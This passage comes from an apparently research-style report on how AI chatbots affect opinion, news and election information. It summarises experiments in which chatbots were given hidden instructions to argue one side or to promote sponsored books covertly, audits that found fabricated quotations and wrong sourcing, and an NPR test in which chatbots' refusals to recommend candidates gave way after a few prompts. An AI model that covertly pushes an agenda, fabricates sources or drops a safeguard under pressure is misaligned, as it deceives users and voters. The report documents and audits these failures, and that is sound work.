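Part of the gap comes from low exposure. The chatbot with the hidden instruction mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and in some of those it hedged instead of arguing its assigned side. Four in ten of its users never encountered the topic. The instruction raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of just under 0.07 SD on the people the arguments reached. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, which leaves a fivefold gap.

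The arguments were also much shorter. In a typical conversation where the chatbot brought up basic income, the sentences that named the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Because the chatbot had to wait for a natural opening, its argument was an aside in a conversation about something else, such as the user's finances. In the open conversation, basic income was the whole subject, and the participant had to respond to the arguments.

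Hearing more of these asides didn't seem to shift people's opinions further. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to make one. The third of participants with the most predicted chances had 2.4 times as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as the third with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

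Timing probably also matters. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people with the hidden instruction had last encountered an argument weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to bring up basic income, the effect was 0.099 SD if they had such a conversation in the 24 hours before the survey and 0.059 SD if they had one in the previous seven days. This fits an effect that fades, but the comparison is only suggestive because people who talk about the economy just before a survey may differ from others.

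Before the main experiment, the same researchers tested a case between these two. They gave each participant's chatbot a hidden instruction, which applied only when social media came up, either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.101 SD three weeks later. After nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

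| Condition | Who brought up the subject | What the chatbot did | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction on basic income | The chatbot, when it found an opening | Added a sentence or two, at most once per conversation | 0.034 SD after eight weeks |
| Hidden instruction on social media | The participant, at the researchers' request | Argued one side and looked for sources that supported it | 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD three weeks later |
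| Open persuasion on basic income | The researchers, in a survey | Argued against the participant's view throughout | 0.36 SD immediately afterward |

The social media test was a preliminary trial that the researchers had not registered in advance, and it used a different subject, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Still, the chatbot hid its aim in both the first and middle rows, and its effect was about five times as large in the middle row. This suggests that secrecy itself doesn't make persuasion weak.

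Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could not easily use a chatbot to persuade the public without anyone noticing. Their evidence is good for casual use. They cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting. But a voter who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure has already raised the subject, so the low overall share is weak evidence about the chatbot's effect on that voter.

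### Does this apply to professionals?

Clerks and analysts who consult a model usually raise the contested subject themselves, so a biased model can influence them without having to introduce the subject. Their use is therefore probably closer to the directed discussion of social media than to casual use, although none of these experiments tested professionals at work.

Several of the results support it. Professionals often decide soon after they consult the model, so the effect has less time to fade. People in the book experiment also asked the chatbot about a choice they were about to make. Concealed promotion raised the share who chose a sponsored book from 22% to 41%.

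The social media test also changed what people believed about the evidence. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health fell by 0.19 SD and was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. People's own views on whether social media does more good than harm shifted by only 0.07 SD. The chatbot had instructions to look for evidence of benefits when it searched the web and to feature the sources that supported them, as a biased research tool might. For someone reviewing evidence, a wrong impression of what experts think could matter more than a change in personal opinion.

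The size of the effect on professionals is much less certain. In the illustration with 100,000 cases, a slight bias raised the chance of one outcome from 50% to 53%. If judgments follow a bell curve and each decision depends on whether a judgment falls above a threshold, that is a shift of about 0.075 standard deviations. This is about twice the effect that Velez and colleagues measured for the hidden instruction on basic income, and less than half the effect they measured in the social media test. The chatbot in the social media test argued one side on purpose, so a slighter bias would probably move people less.

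The main counter-argument is that professionals know their field, consult other sources, and have to justify their conclusions to an editor, a higher court or a reviewing colleague. The people in these experiments had little to lose, and many of the questions had no right answer. Some results fit this objection. In the first writing experiment, people who took longer wrote less biased posts. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, Democrats who said they knew more about AI were less affected on one of the two types of topic.

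But expertise is more useful for spotting a false statement than for noticing that a document is missing. Accountability has a similar limit, because a reviewer can check whether the stated reasons support the conclusion, but a biased selection of real evidence can provide good reasons. The flight crews in the automation bias research of the 1990s were both trained and accountable, and they still overlooked problems the machine had not flagged. There are also signs of over-reliance among legal reviewers and of automation bias among officials. So expertise and accountability may well reduce the effect, but there is little reason to assume they eliminate it.

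An experiment could settle this by giving working professionals realistic files from their own field, each with evidence so balanced that independent experts split about equally. An AI assistant would summarize each file and answer questions about it, leaning slightly toward one outcome for a random half of the files and toward the other for the rest. Everything it said would be accurate, so the bias would come only from which facts it included and emphasized. Half the participants would have to defend their decisions to a senior colleague, and a group of laypeople would judge the same files.

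Such an experiment could be moderate in size and still detect the basic effect. If the lean moved decisions by 3 percentage points in each direction, one outcome would occur in 53% of the files where the assistant leaned toward it and 47% of the others. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability would take about 2,200 decisions, or 110 professionals with 20 files each. It would take somewhat more if each person's decisions were correlated.

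Testing whether accountability halves the effect would be much harder. It would take about 35,000 decisions with a bias this slight, so a first experiment would have to use a stronger one. If the assistant swayed accountable professionals about as much as laypeople, the counter-argument would fail. If it swayed laypeople but hardly affected the professionals, we could infer little about courts, newsrooms or intelligence agencies from public opinion experiments.

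## Audits of news answers and of AI used to check sources

Experiments can show how people respond to a biased assistant, but not how often the assistants already in use mislead them. To measure this in news, auditors have asked these assistants real questions and had journalists score the answers. Others have tested whether chatbots can check sources as a reporter would, such as by tracing a quotation or identifying a photograph.

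### How the EBU and BBC audit worked

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/EBU, 2025) is one of the largest of these audits. It was led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and involved 22 broadcasters across 18 countries and 14 languages. The broadcasters chose 30 questions based on what their audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?". In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity these questions. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories, which brought the total to 3,062 scored answers. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

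The 271 journalists who scored the answers didn't know which assistant had written them. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing (adding a judgment that the cited source doesn't contain) and context. A problem counted as significant if it materially affected the answer, for example by misleading the reader about the facts. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, and few readers would spend that long.

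In total, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had a significant problem with sourcing. The assistants differed widely:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Missing context | Quotations (in answers that had any) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |

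Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems. Without it, the sourcing figure falls from 31% to 18%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited information to the broadcaster wrongly or in a way that could not be verified. The test may have encouraged this by beginning every question with a request to use that broadcaster's sources where possible, but the other three assistants got the same request and did this in no more than 4% of their answers. The four were much closer on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

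The context score comes closest to measuring omissions. Copilot, for instance, cited a Czech article about a radio debate but reported only one of the two opposing views. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Both of ChatGPT's numbers were real, but leaving out the 29 made the share look like 11% instead of 86%.

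The scores have weaknesses. The broadcasters were judging how AI companies used their journalism, and some of them are in dispute with those companies over that use. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, probably in part because some journalists were stricter than others. A second check concentrated on the significant problems that the first journalist had flagged, so it would probably not have caught an omission that the first journalist overlooked.

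### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Between the two tests, the share of answers that the BBC scored as having a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but the second set of questions may have been easier. The broadcasters had to agree on those questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

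The models in the 2025 audit are now old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models. Yet the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). More recent tests used different methods, so their results aren't directly comparable with the audit's.

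For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and left it unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers. Four search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages, although NPR counted a page as a failure only if all its relevant links gave false information. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them.

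This is a good result for chatbots, but it depends on what other people have published. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack and colleagues on false stories with little reliable coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Newsrooms are most likely to need help with claims that nobody has checked yet, which the models handle less well.

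Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that, a month after NPR's test, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, found chatbots giving users content from Russian state outlets under sanctions. This is compatible with NPR's finding, because a chatbot can refuse to repeat a known falsehood and still rely on a state outlet for its account of a war.

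### Can chatbots check a source, a photograph or a claim?

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools on a basic form of source verification. Its researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers.

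Later in 2025, the Tow Center asked seven chatbots for the location, date and photographer of news photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers were correct on all three. Chatbots can be better at narrower tasks. In June 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat asked 20 models where 25 travel photographs had been taken, and some of OpenAI's models beat Google Lens, an image search tool. A reporter could use a guessed location as a lead to check against maps, but a wrong date or photographer is harder to notice.

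These results are more than a year old, and current models with better search would probably score higher. But an answer can still look better supported than it is. Abu-Fadel cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found in 2026 that about 11% of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews weren't supported by the pages they cited. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it.

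Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a reply to ask it to check a post, and its answer is public. In August 2025, users asked about a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza, and Grok replied that it showed a child in Yemen in 2018. In fact, a photographer for the news agency AFP had taken the picture that month. Grok conceded the error when users challenged it, then repeated the error the next day. People who trusted the first answer would have dismissed real evidence as fake.

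In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied about 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and 14% of the time one rated it true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 55% of the time and Perplexity 58%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so the chatbots did slightly worse than the fact-checkers.

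This work did look at direction, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts by Republicans as inaccurate than posts by Democrats. The chatbots may be biased, or the Republican posts that users asked about may have been less accurate. To tell these apart, researchers would need independent verdicts on many posts from each side, and 100 posts are too few. It matters which explanation is right because readers' beliefs tend to follow an AI fact-check even when it is wrong.

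### How an error gets from an assistant into print

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer, that quoted sentences he had never written. The reporter later explained that he had been using AI tools to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog but had ended up with ChatGPT's paraphrases. He put them in quotation marks, and the editors didn't check them against the blog. Shambaugh noticed the false quotations as soon as he read the article and pointed them out publicly, and the site retracted the article.

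In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 books didn't exist, although most of their supposed authors did. A freelancer had asked an AI tool for recommendations and hadn't checked them. His employer, a syndication company, sold the list to newspapers as part of a supplement, and the *Sun-Times* didn't review it before printing. Readers who looked for the books exposed the mistake.

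In the third case, the writer was also fabricated. *Wired* published an article under the name of a freelancer, Margaux Blanchard, about couples who married inside a video game. Its editors became suspicious when the writer couldn't provide ordinary payment details. They ran the article through two AI detection tools, and both classified it as likely human work. *Wired* retracted it in August 2025 and admitted skipping its usual fact-check. Separately, the editor of another magazine had received a pitch under the same name about a town he could find no trace of, and alerted the trade publication Press Gazette.

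People discovered all these errors by looking for something that turned out not to exist. Omissions can't be discovered this way. For example, if an assistant never mentions a relevant expert to a reporter, that expert has no article to complain about.

### How journalists use AI and what newsrooms require

A Reuters Institute survey of about 1,000 British journalists in late 2024 found that 56% used AI for work at least weekly. Most used it for language tasks such as transcription, but 22% used it for story research at least monthly. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of more than 200 journalists, mainly in developing countries, more than 80% used AI, but only 13% said their employer had an official policy on it. Both surveys are old for this subject, and use has probably grown since.

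Newsrooms that have rules on AI usually make a person responsible for checking its output. The Associated Press, for example, has told its staff since 2023 to treat such output as "unvetted source material". The rule is sensible for facts and quotations, and following it would have caught the errors at Ars Technica and the *Sun-Times*. It works less well when the AI system's selection of material is biased, unless the reporter also searches without the system.

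In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (August 2026), 20 media managers describe redesigning their workflows because human oversight is increasingly under pressure.

Disclosure laws don't address AI used for research. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026), from the Media and Journalism Research Center, explains that the rule does not ban newsrooms from using AI. The rule also exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A reporter who used an AI assistant to help choose sources but wrote every word would not have to disclose that use.

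### Why an accuracy score can miss a bias

Suppose two assistants each give 100 answers about a labor dispute, and ten of each assistant's answers are misleading. Five of the first assistant's misleading answers favor the employer and five favor the union, while all ten of the second's favor the employer. An audit that only counts errors would score both at 90%. It would also miss any slant in the 90 answers that passed.

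The EBU and BBC audit totals errors without separating them by which side they favor. When a Canadian broadcaster asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot presented the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had rejected it. When a German broadcaster asked the same question, Perplexity described the formula as "politically motivated", although its sources had not described it that way. The first answer helps Trump and the second hurts him. The journalists described each significant problem in writing, so someone could use those descriptions to record which side each one favored.

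Auditors would still have to agree on what neutral coverage looks like, which is harder than agreeing on a death toll. Counting how often an assistant cites each outlet avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't require judging the answer.

### Which outlets assistants cite and leave out

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) covers about 366,000 citations in answers that models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users in spring 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67% of OpenAI's news citations, 32% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's, and Reuters alone received 23% of OpenAI's.

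Yang measured each outlet's political lean using data on which outlets registered Democrats and Republicans share on Twitter. Most citations went to outlets in the center. Left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% (OpenAI) and 26% (Google) of news citations, while right-leaning outlets received no more than 1.2% from any company. Low-quality outlets were also rarely cited.

The gap between left and right is large, but the measure exaggerates it somewhat. An outlet counts as left-leaning if mostly Democrats share it, so the list includes Spain's *El País*, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC, whose position in American politics means little. There is also no agreed figure for how often a neutral system would cite right-leaning outlets. Earlier audits found that Google's ordinary search results lean the same way, so some of the pattern in AI search may come from ordinary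 search.

Users' choices did not correct the lean in the sources. The data came from a site where people see two answers and choose the better one. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the lean nor the quality of the outlets had a detectable effect on the choice, though people tended to prefer longer answers. A company that improves its product using such ratings would therefore get no signal that its sources lean one way.

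The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four tools in late 2025 and published the results in *Revealed* (2026):

| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Answers that cited it | Answers that cited the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 36% |

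ChatGPT cited the *Telegraph* in 4% of its answers, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. All three lean right, while the *Guardian* leans left. A reader could not have told from any single answer that the country's most widely used news source was missing.

The tools may have cited the *Guardian* so often without anyone having preferred its politics. The BBC tries to block AI companies' crawlers, and the *Guardian* has a licensing deal with OpenAI. But that deal can't explain why Gemini also cited the *Guardian* most, and blocking doesn't always work. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) points out that Perplexity cited the BBC heavily despite the block. The sample was small, another AI model wrote the questions, and IPPR warns that the sources a tool cites can change overnight.

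The EBU and BBC audit could easily have missed this kind of gap. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI crawlers, but they lifted the blocks while they collected the answers. The assistants therefore had access to journalism that they may lack in everyday use, and the testers asked for it by name.

When news sites block AI crawlers, AI-written text can fill the gaps, as can state media. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four AI search engines cited AI-generated pages in answers about politics, health and the environment. The paper also cites earlier research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites with misinformation do. Through AI-generated pages, one system's output can become another's evidence.

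### How the AI companies responded

When the EBU and BBC audit appeared, the Reuters news agency noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had previously said they were trying to solve the problem of invented answers. Only those two companies replied to the Tow Center, and neither addressed its specific findings. A Google spokesperson disputed NPR's method, telling NPR that many of the responses NPR had counted as failures still gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare". This is a reasonable objection to using NPR's figures to estimate what ordinary users see.

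The companies have mostly addressed the choice of outlets by discussing access. Perplexity told Press Gazette that it respects publishers' blocks and had changed its agreements with the outside companies that collect pages for it. Google said it was exploring ways for sites to opt out of its AI search features. In these replies, neither company explained how its tools choose among the outlets they can read. IPPR wants AI companies to publish this information in a standard label, like the nutrition label on food.

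Microsoft told NPR that its answers are based on search results and encouraged users to check the sources. Checking is easier when the answer names them. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 recent Canadian news articles with web search on. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time, ranging from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. When the researchers asked for sources directly, the models named one in 74% to 97% of answers. Claude was both the main AI tool in the research and one of the models tested, so small differences between the four warrant caution. But the gap between default and prompted answers is large, and the companies could close much of it by changing the default.

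## Audits of voting information

Answers about how to vote are easier to score than answers about the news, because election offices publish the correct ones. AI Democracy Projects (2024) warned that hundreds of small mistakes by chatbots could frustrate people into not voting. About half of the answers in its 2024 tests contained incorrect information, according to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but audits before the November 2026 midterms still reported failure rates from 0% to 90%.

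### Four audits before the midterms

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of the *Washington Post* asked six popular chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, and collected more than 3,000 guides. 48% of the guides omitted the address's congressional district, although every voter had a House race on the ballot. Of the guides that included a district, 22% had the wrong one, so they showed voters candidates they couldn't vote for.

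Some coverage confused these two figures. Wilkins (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. But 52% of the guides named a district, and 22% of those named the wrong one, which is about 11% of all the guides.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the largest audit from the Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have made a voter miss a deadline, go to vote on the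 wrong day or skip a required step.

In June 2026, ISD asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen questions per state were ordinary, such as whether a voter can vote by mail. ISD wrote a full answer to each from official sources and scored the models' answers against it. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. The other five questions per state contained false or misleading claims, which the models endorsed 1% of the time in English and 2% in Spanish.

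States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports the lowest error rate. In fall 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's contained a factual error. In early 2026, none of 402 answers contained one. But ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

| Audit | Products | Subject | Wrong or outdated | Incomplete or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
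| Schaul and Duncan | Six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Alexa+ | The ballot at one address | About 11% of guides named the wrong district | 48% named no district |
| Gardner | Seven products, including Copilot and Google's AI search | Voting logistics | 13.9% | 14% gave no answer, on a small set of questions |
| ISD | Default free models from six companies | State voting rules | 12% | 16% |
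| States United | ChatGPT and Google AI | State voting rules and candidates | 0% in the second round | 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers on candidates for governor |

### Why the rates differ

The audits differ most in what they count as a failure. Three of the four found that 11% to 14% of answers were wrong or outdated. This match is partly a coincidence, because the audits covered different kinds of mistakes, such as wrong districts and wrong deadlines, but their results are still closer than their headline figures suggest.

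The audits also treat missing answers differently. Schaul and Duncan penalized chatbots for not naming a district. States United argued that the only responsible response to a voter asking for a polling place is to refer them to the official lookup tool, because a chatbot can't match an address to precinct maps. In the *Post*'s test, ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Ignoring missing answers favors cautious chatbots over ones that guess, and penalizing missing answers does the reverse.

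The wording of a question also affects the answer. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but officials will still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and four of those explained the signature check. The models could evidently find the information, but a voter who didn't already know about the rule would probably not have learned of it.

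An audit's average also depends on which products it includes. In the IFPG study, Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In ISD's test, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. ISD asked each question only once per model and language, so small differences may be chance.

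Both audits tested some models through an API, a connection for software developers, rather than through the apps voters use. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive in the IFPG study. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers from the API and the app and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's reporting on the dispute.

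The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to four chatbots. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, while almost 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three criteria, so it can't show how often the chatbots were biased, or toward whom. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the most professional-looking answers in the study, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors.

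### How errors on other websites reached voters

Schaul and Duncan traced some of the wrong answers to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had put the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he told the *Post*. He has since corrected the page.

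A voter who followed ChatGPT's link would have found the same error on the linked page, and a second chatbot might have repeated it from that page. The official district map would have revealed the error, but a voter who already had an answer and a source had little reason to check the map.

Chatbots also relied heavily on the Ballot Brief, a larger site produced mostly by AI tools. Its founder, a former executive at the video platform Rumble, says the site draws on official government sources. Sites like these can fill gaps in the information available about local races. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's story, campaigns and influence operations now write material specifically for chatbots to repeat.

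In October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented survey data. In *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), Innovating for the Public Good searched the answers from its audit and found 869 that quoted a Wedgewood poll, or about 0.6% of the total. These answers covered 15 of the 63 races and appeared on 83 of the 85 days of data collection. None cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited sites that collect polls from many firms and had included Wedgewood's figures.

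Nobody had detected the failures in these answers before the admission. Each figure matched its cited source, which was usually familiar. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none that the researchers reviewed questioned the pollster. The fraud came to light only after one of the poll-collecting sites examined the firm's raw data. Newspapers had also used the polls, so the chatbots were repeating an error that people had failed to catch.

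### What changed after reporters called

Amazon told the *Post* that it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused Alexa's ability to create voter guides. OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT handled such requests after the reporters contacted it. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve its responses to requests for voting advice.

These changes show that audits can lead to quick corrections, but they also make the audits outdated. A reader who repeats the test a week later may get different answers and can't tell whether the company fixed the underlying problem or only the responses that reporters had asked about. Newspapers publish correction notices that earlier readers can find, but in the statements the *Post* quoted, no company mentioned contacting people who had already received a wrong guide.

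### Chatbots as voting advisers

Before the Netherlands' parliamentary election in October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested whether chatbots favor particular parties, which counting errors about districts and deadlines can't show. It gave four chatbots the views of invented voters and compared the chatbots' recommendations with those of two established Dutch voting-advice websites. The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Other parties rarely came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs.

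An audit that measured only the average left-right lean could have missed this bias, because the two parties are on opposite sides and recommendations for one would partly cancel out recommendations for the other. Parties in the center would still have lost out. Users probably would not have noticed either, because a left-wing voter who is told to vote for a left-wing party has no reason to be suspicious. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* also reports that ChatGPT and Gemini favor certain parties when users ask whom to vote for.

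The closest American equivalent is a small NPR test reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, NPR asked five chatbots about New York races while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five refused to recommend candidates at first. After two or three prompts, in some of which the user claimed to be in a hurry, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative but not to the independent. Gemini refused all three.

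The test shows that the refusals were easy to get around, but not that the chatbots favored a side. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent ordinary use. To find a slight lean, testers would need many matched pairs of invented voters, one on each side and equally far from the center. They would then have to compare how often the chatbots refused each side and how well the recommendations fit the voters' views.

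*Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) covers a *Post* analysis of how chatbots describe political issues. ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides. Digital Trends reports that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, a chatbot marketed around conservative and Christian values, frequently gave left-leaning answers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI replied that they aim for neutrality. As with news summaries, the results depend on what the testers consider balanced.

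A model's lean can also change during a campaign. From July 2024, researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected about 16 million answers. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time, which a single test in July could not have detected.

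### How many votes could a slight lean affect?

Estimates of how many voters use chatbots vary with the question asked. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. In a June 2026 poll described by the newsletter Anchor Change, 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter, close to the 8% in Pew's October survey.

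Direct requests for a recommendation are rare. Anthropic told NPR that they appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. Conversations about elections or voting rose sharply by Election Day, when they made up more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most users wanted information, but in judicial races and on ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding.

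If 9% of the people voting on a ballot measure ask a chatbot about it, and a slight lean switches 3% of those who ask from no to yes, then 0.27% of all voters switch. This would change the margin by about 0.5 percentage points, enough to change only a very close result. The 3% is an illustration, and covert persuasion in casual use has had a very small effect. But a lean would probably matter most in low-profile contests like this one, where voters know little beforehand and have few other sources to compare.

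### Who receives the wrong answers?

In ISD's test, every model answered ordinary questions less well in Spanish than in English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and about two-thirds of the drop came from incomplete answers. For example, a voter might learn how to vote by mail but not the deadline. When asked in Spanish whether people can vote by mail in a particular state, the models gave a complete answer 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less than in English.

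The IFPG study found a similar gap in refusals. On the same voting questions, the AI products refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were Spanish-language pages, so some of the gap may exist because election offices publish less in Spanish. Whatever its cause, the gap is a consistent bias against voters who ask in Spanish.

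Error rates also vary by state, mainly depending on how recently the state changed its voting rules. In ISD's test, 7% of answers about Georgia were wrong or outdated, compared with 28% for Ohio. ISD chose states with recent changes or disputes, so the national average may be lower.

In Arizona, the models tended to make the same mistakes. All but Gemini gave an outdated deadline for voters to fix a problem with their ballot signature. The old law allowed five business days after the election, but for 2026 the limit was five calendar days. A voter who followed the old rule would have expected a deadline of Tuesday, November 10, but the actual deadline was Sunday, November 8. Checking with a second chatbot would probably have confirmed the wrong date. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83% across models, so checking with a second chatbot might have helped.

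None of the four audits has reported whether wrong answers harm one major party's voters more than the other's. The IFPG study included questions based on political attacks, but only attacks on Democratic candidates, so it can't compare the parties.

A model with no political lean can also make errors that affect the parties unequally. In ISD's test, all six models warned in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could be enough to invalidate a Pennsylvania mail ballot, although a court had ended that rule in 2025. Democrats have voted by mail more often than Republicans in recent elections, so any mistake about mail ballots probably reaches more Democrats. To measure this, auditors could record which voters each error affects and whether it makes voting seem harder or easier than it is.

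### Chatbots built on official voter guides

Chatbots that draw on reliable material can also help voters. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election and assigned each of them one of three ballot measures. Half used the state's official voter guide online, and the other half used a GPT-4o mini chatbot that retrieved its information from the same guide. Participants then answered questions about their measure, with the guide or chatbot still available.

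On questions that required reading further into the guide, the chatbot group was 18% more accurate and took 10% less time. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. The chatbot did not affect accuracy on basic questions. When participants could explore other ballot measures, those with the chatbot were 73% more likely to do so.

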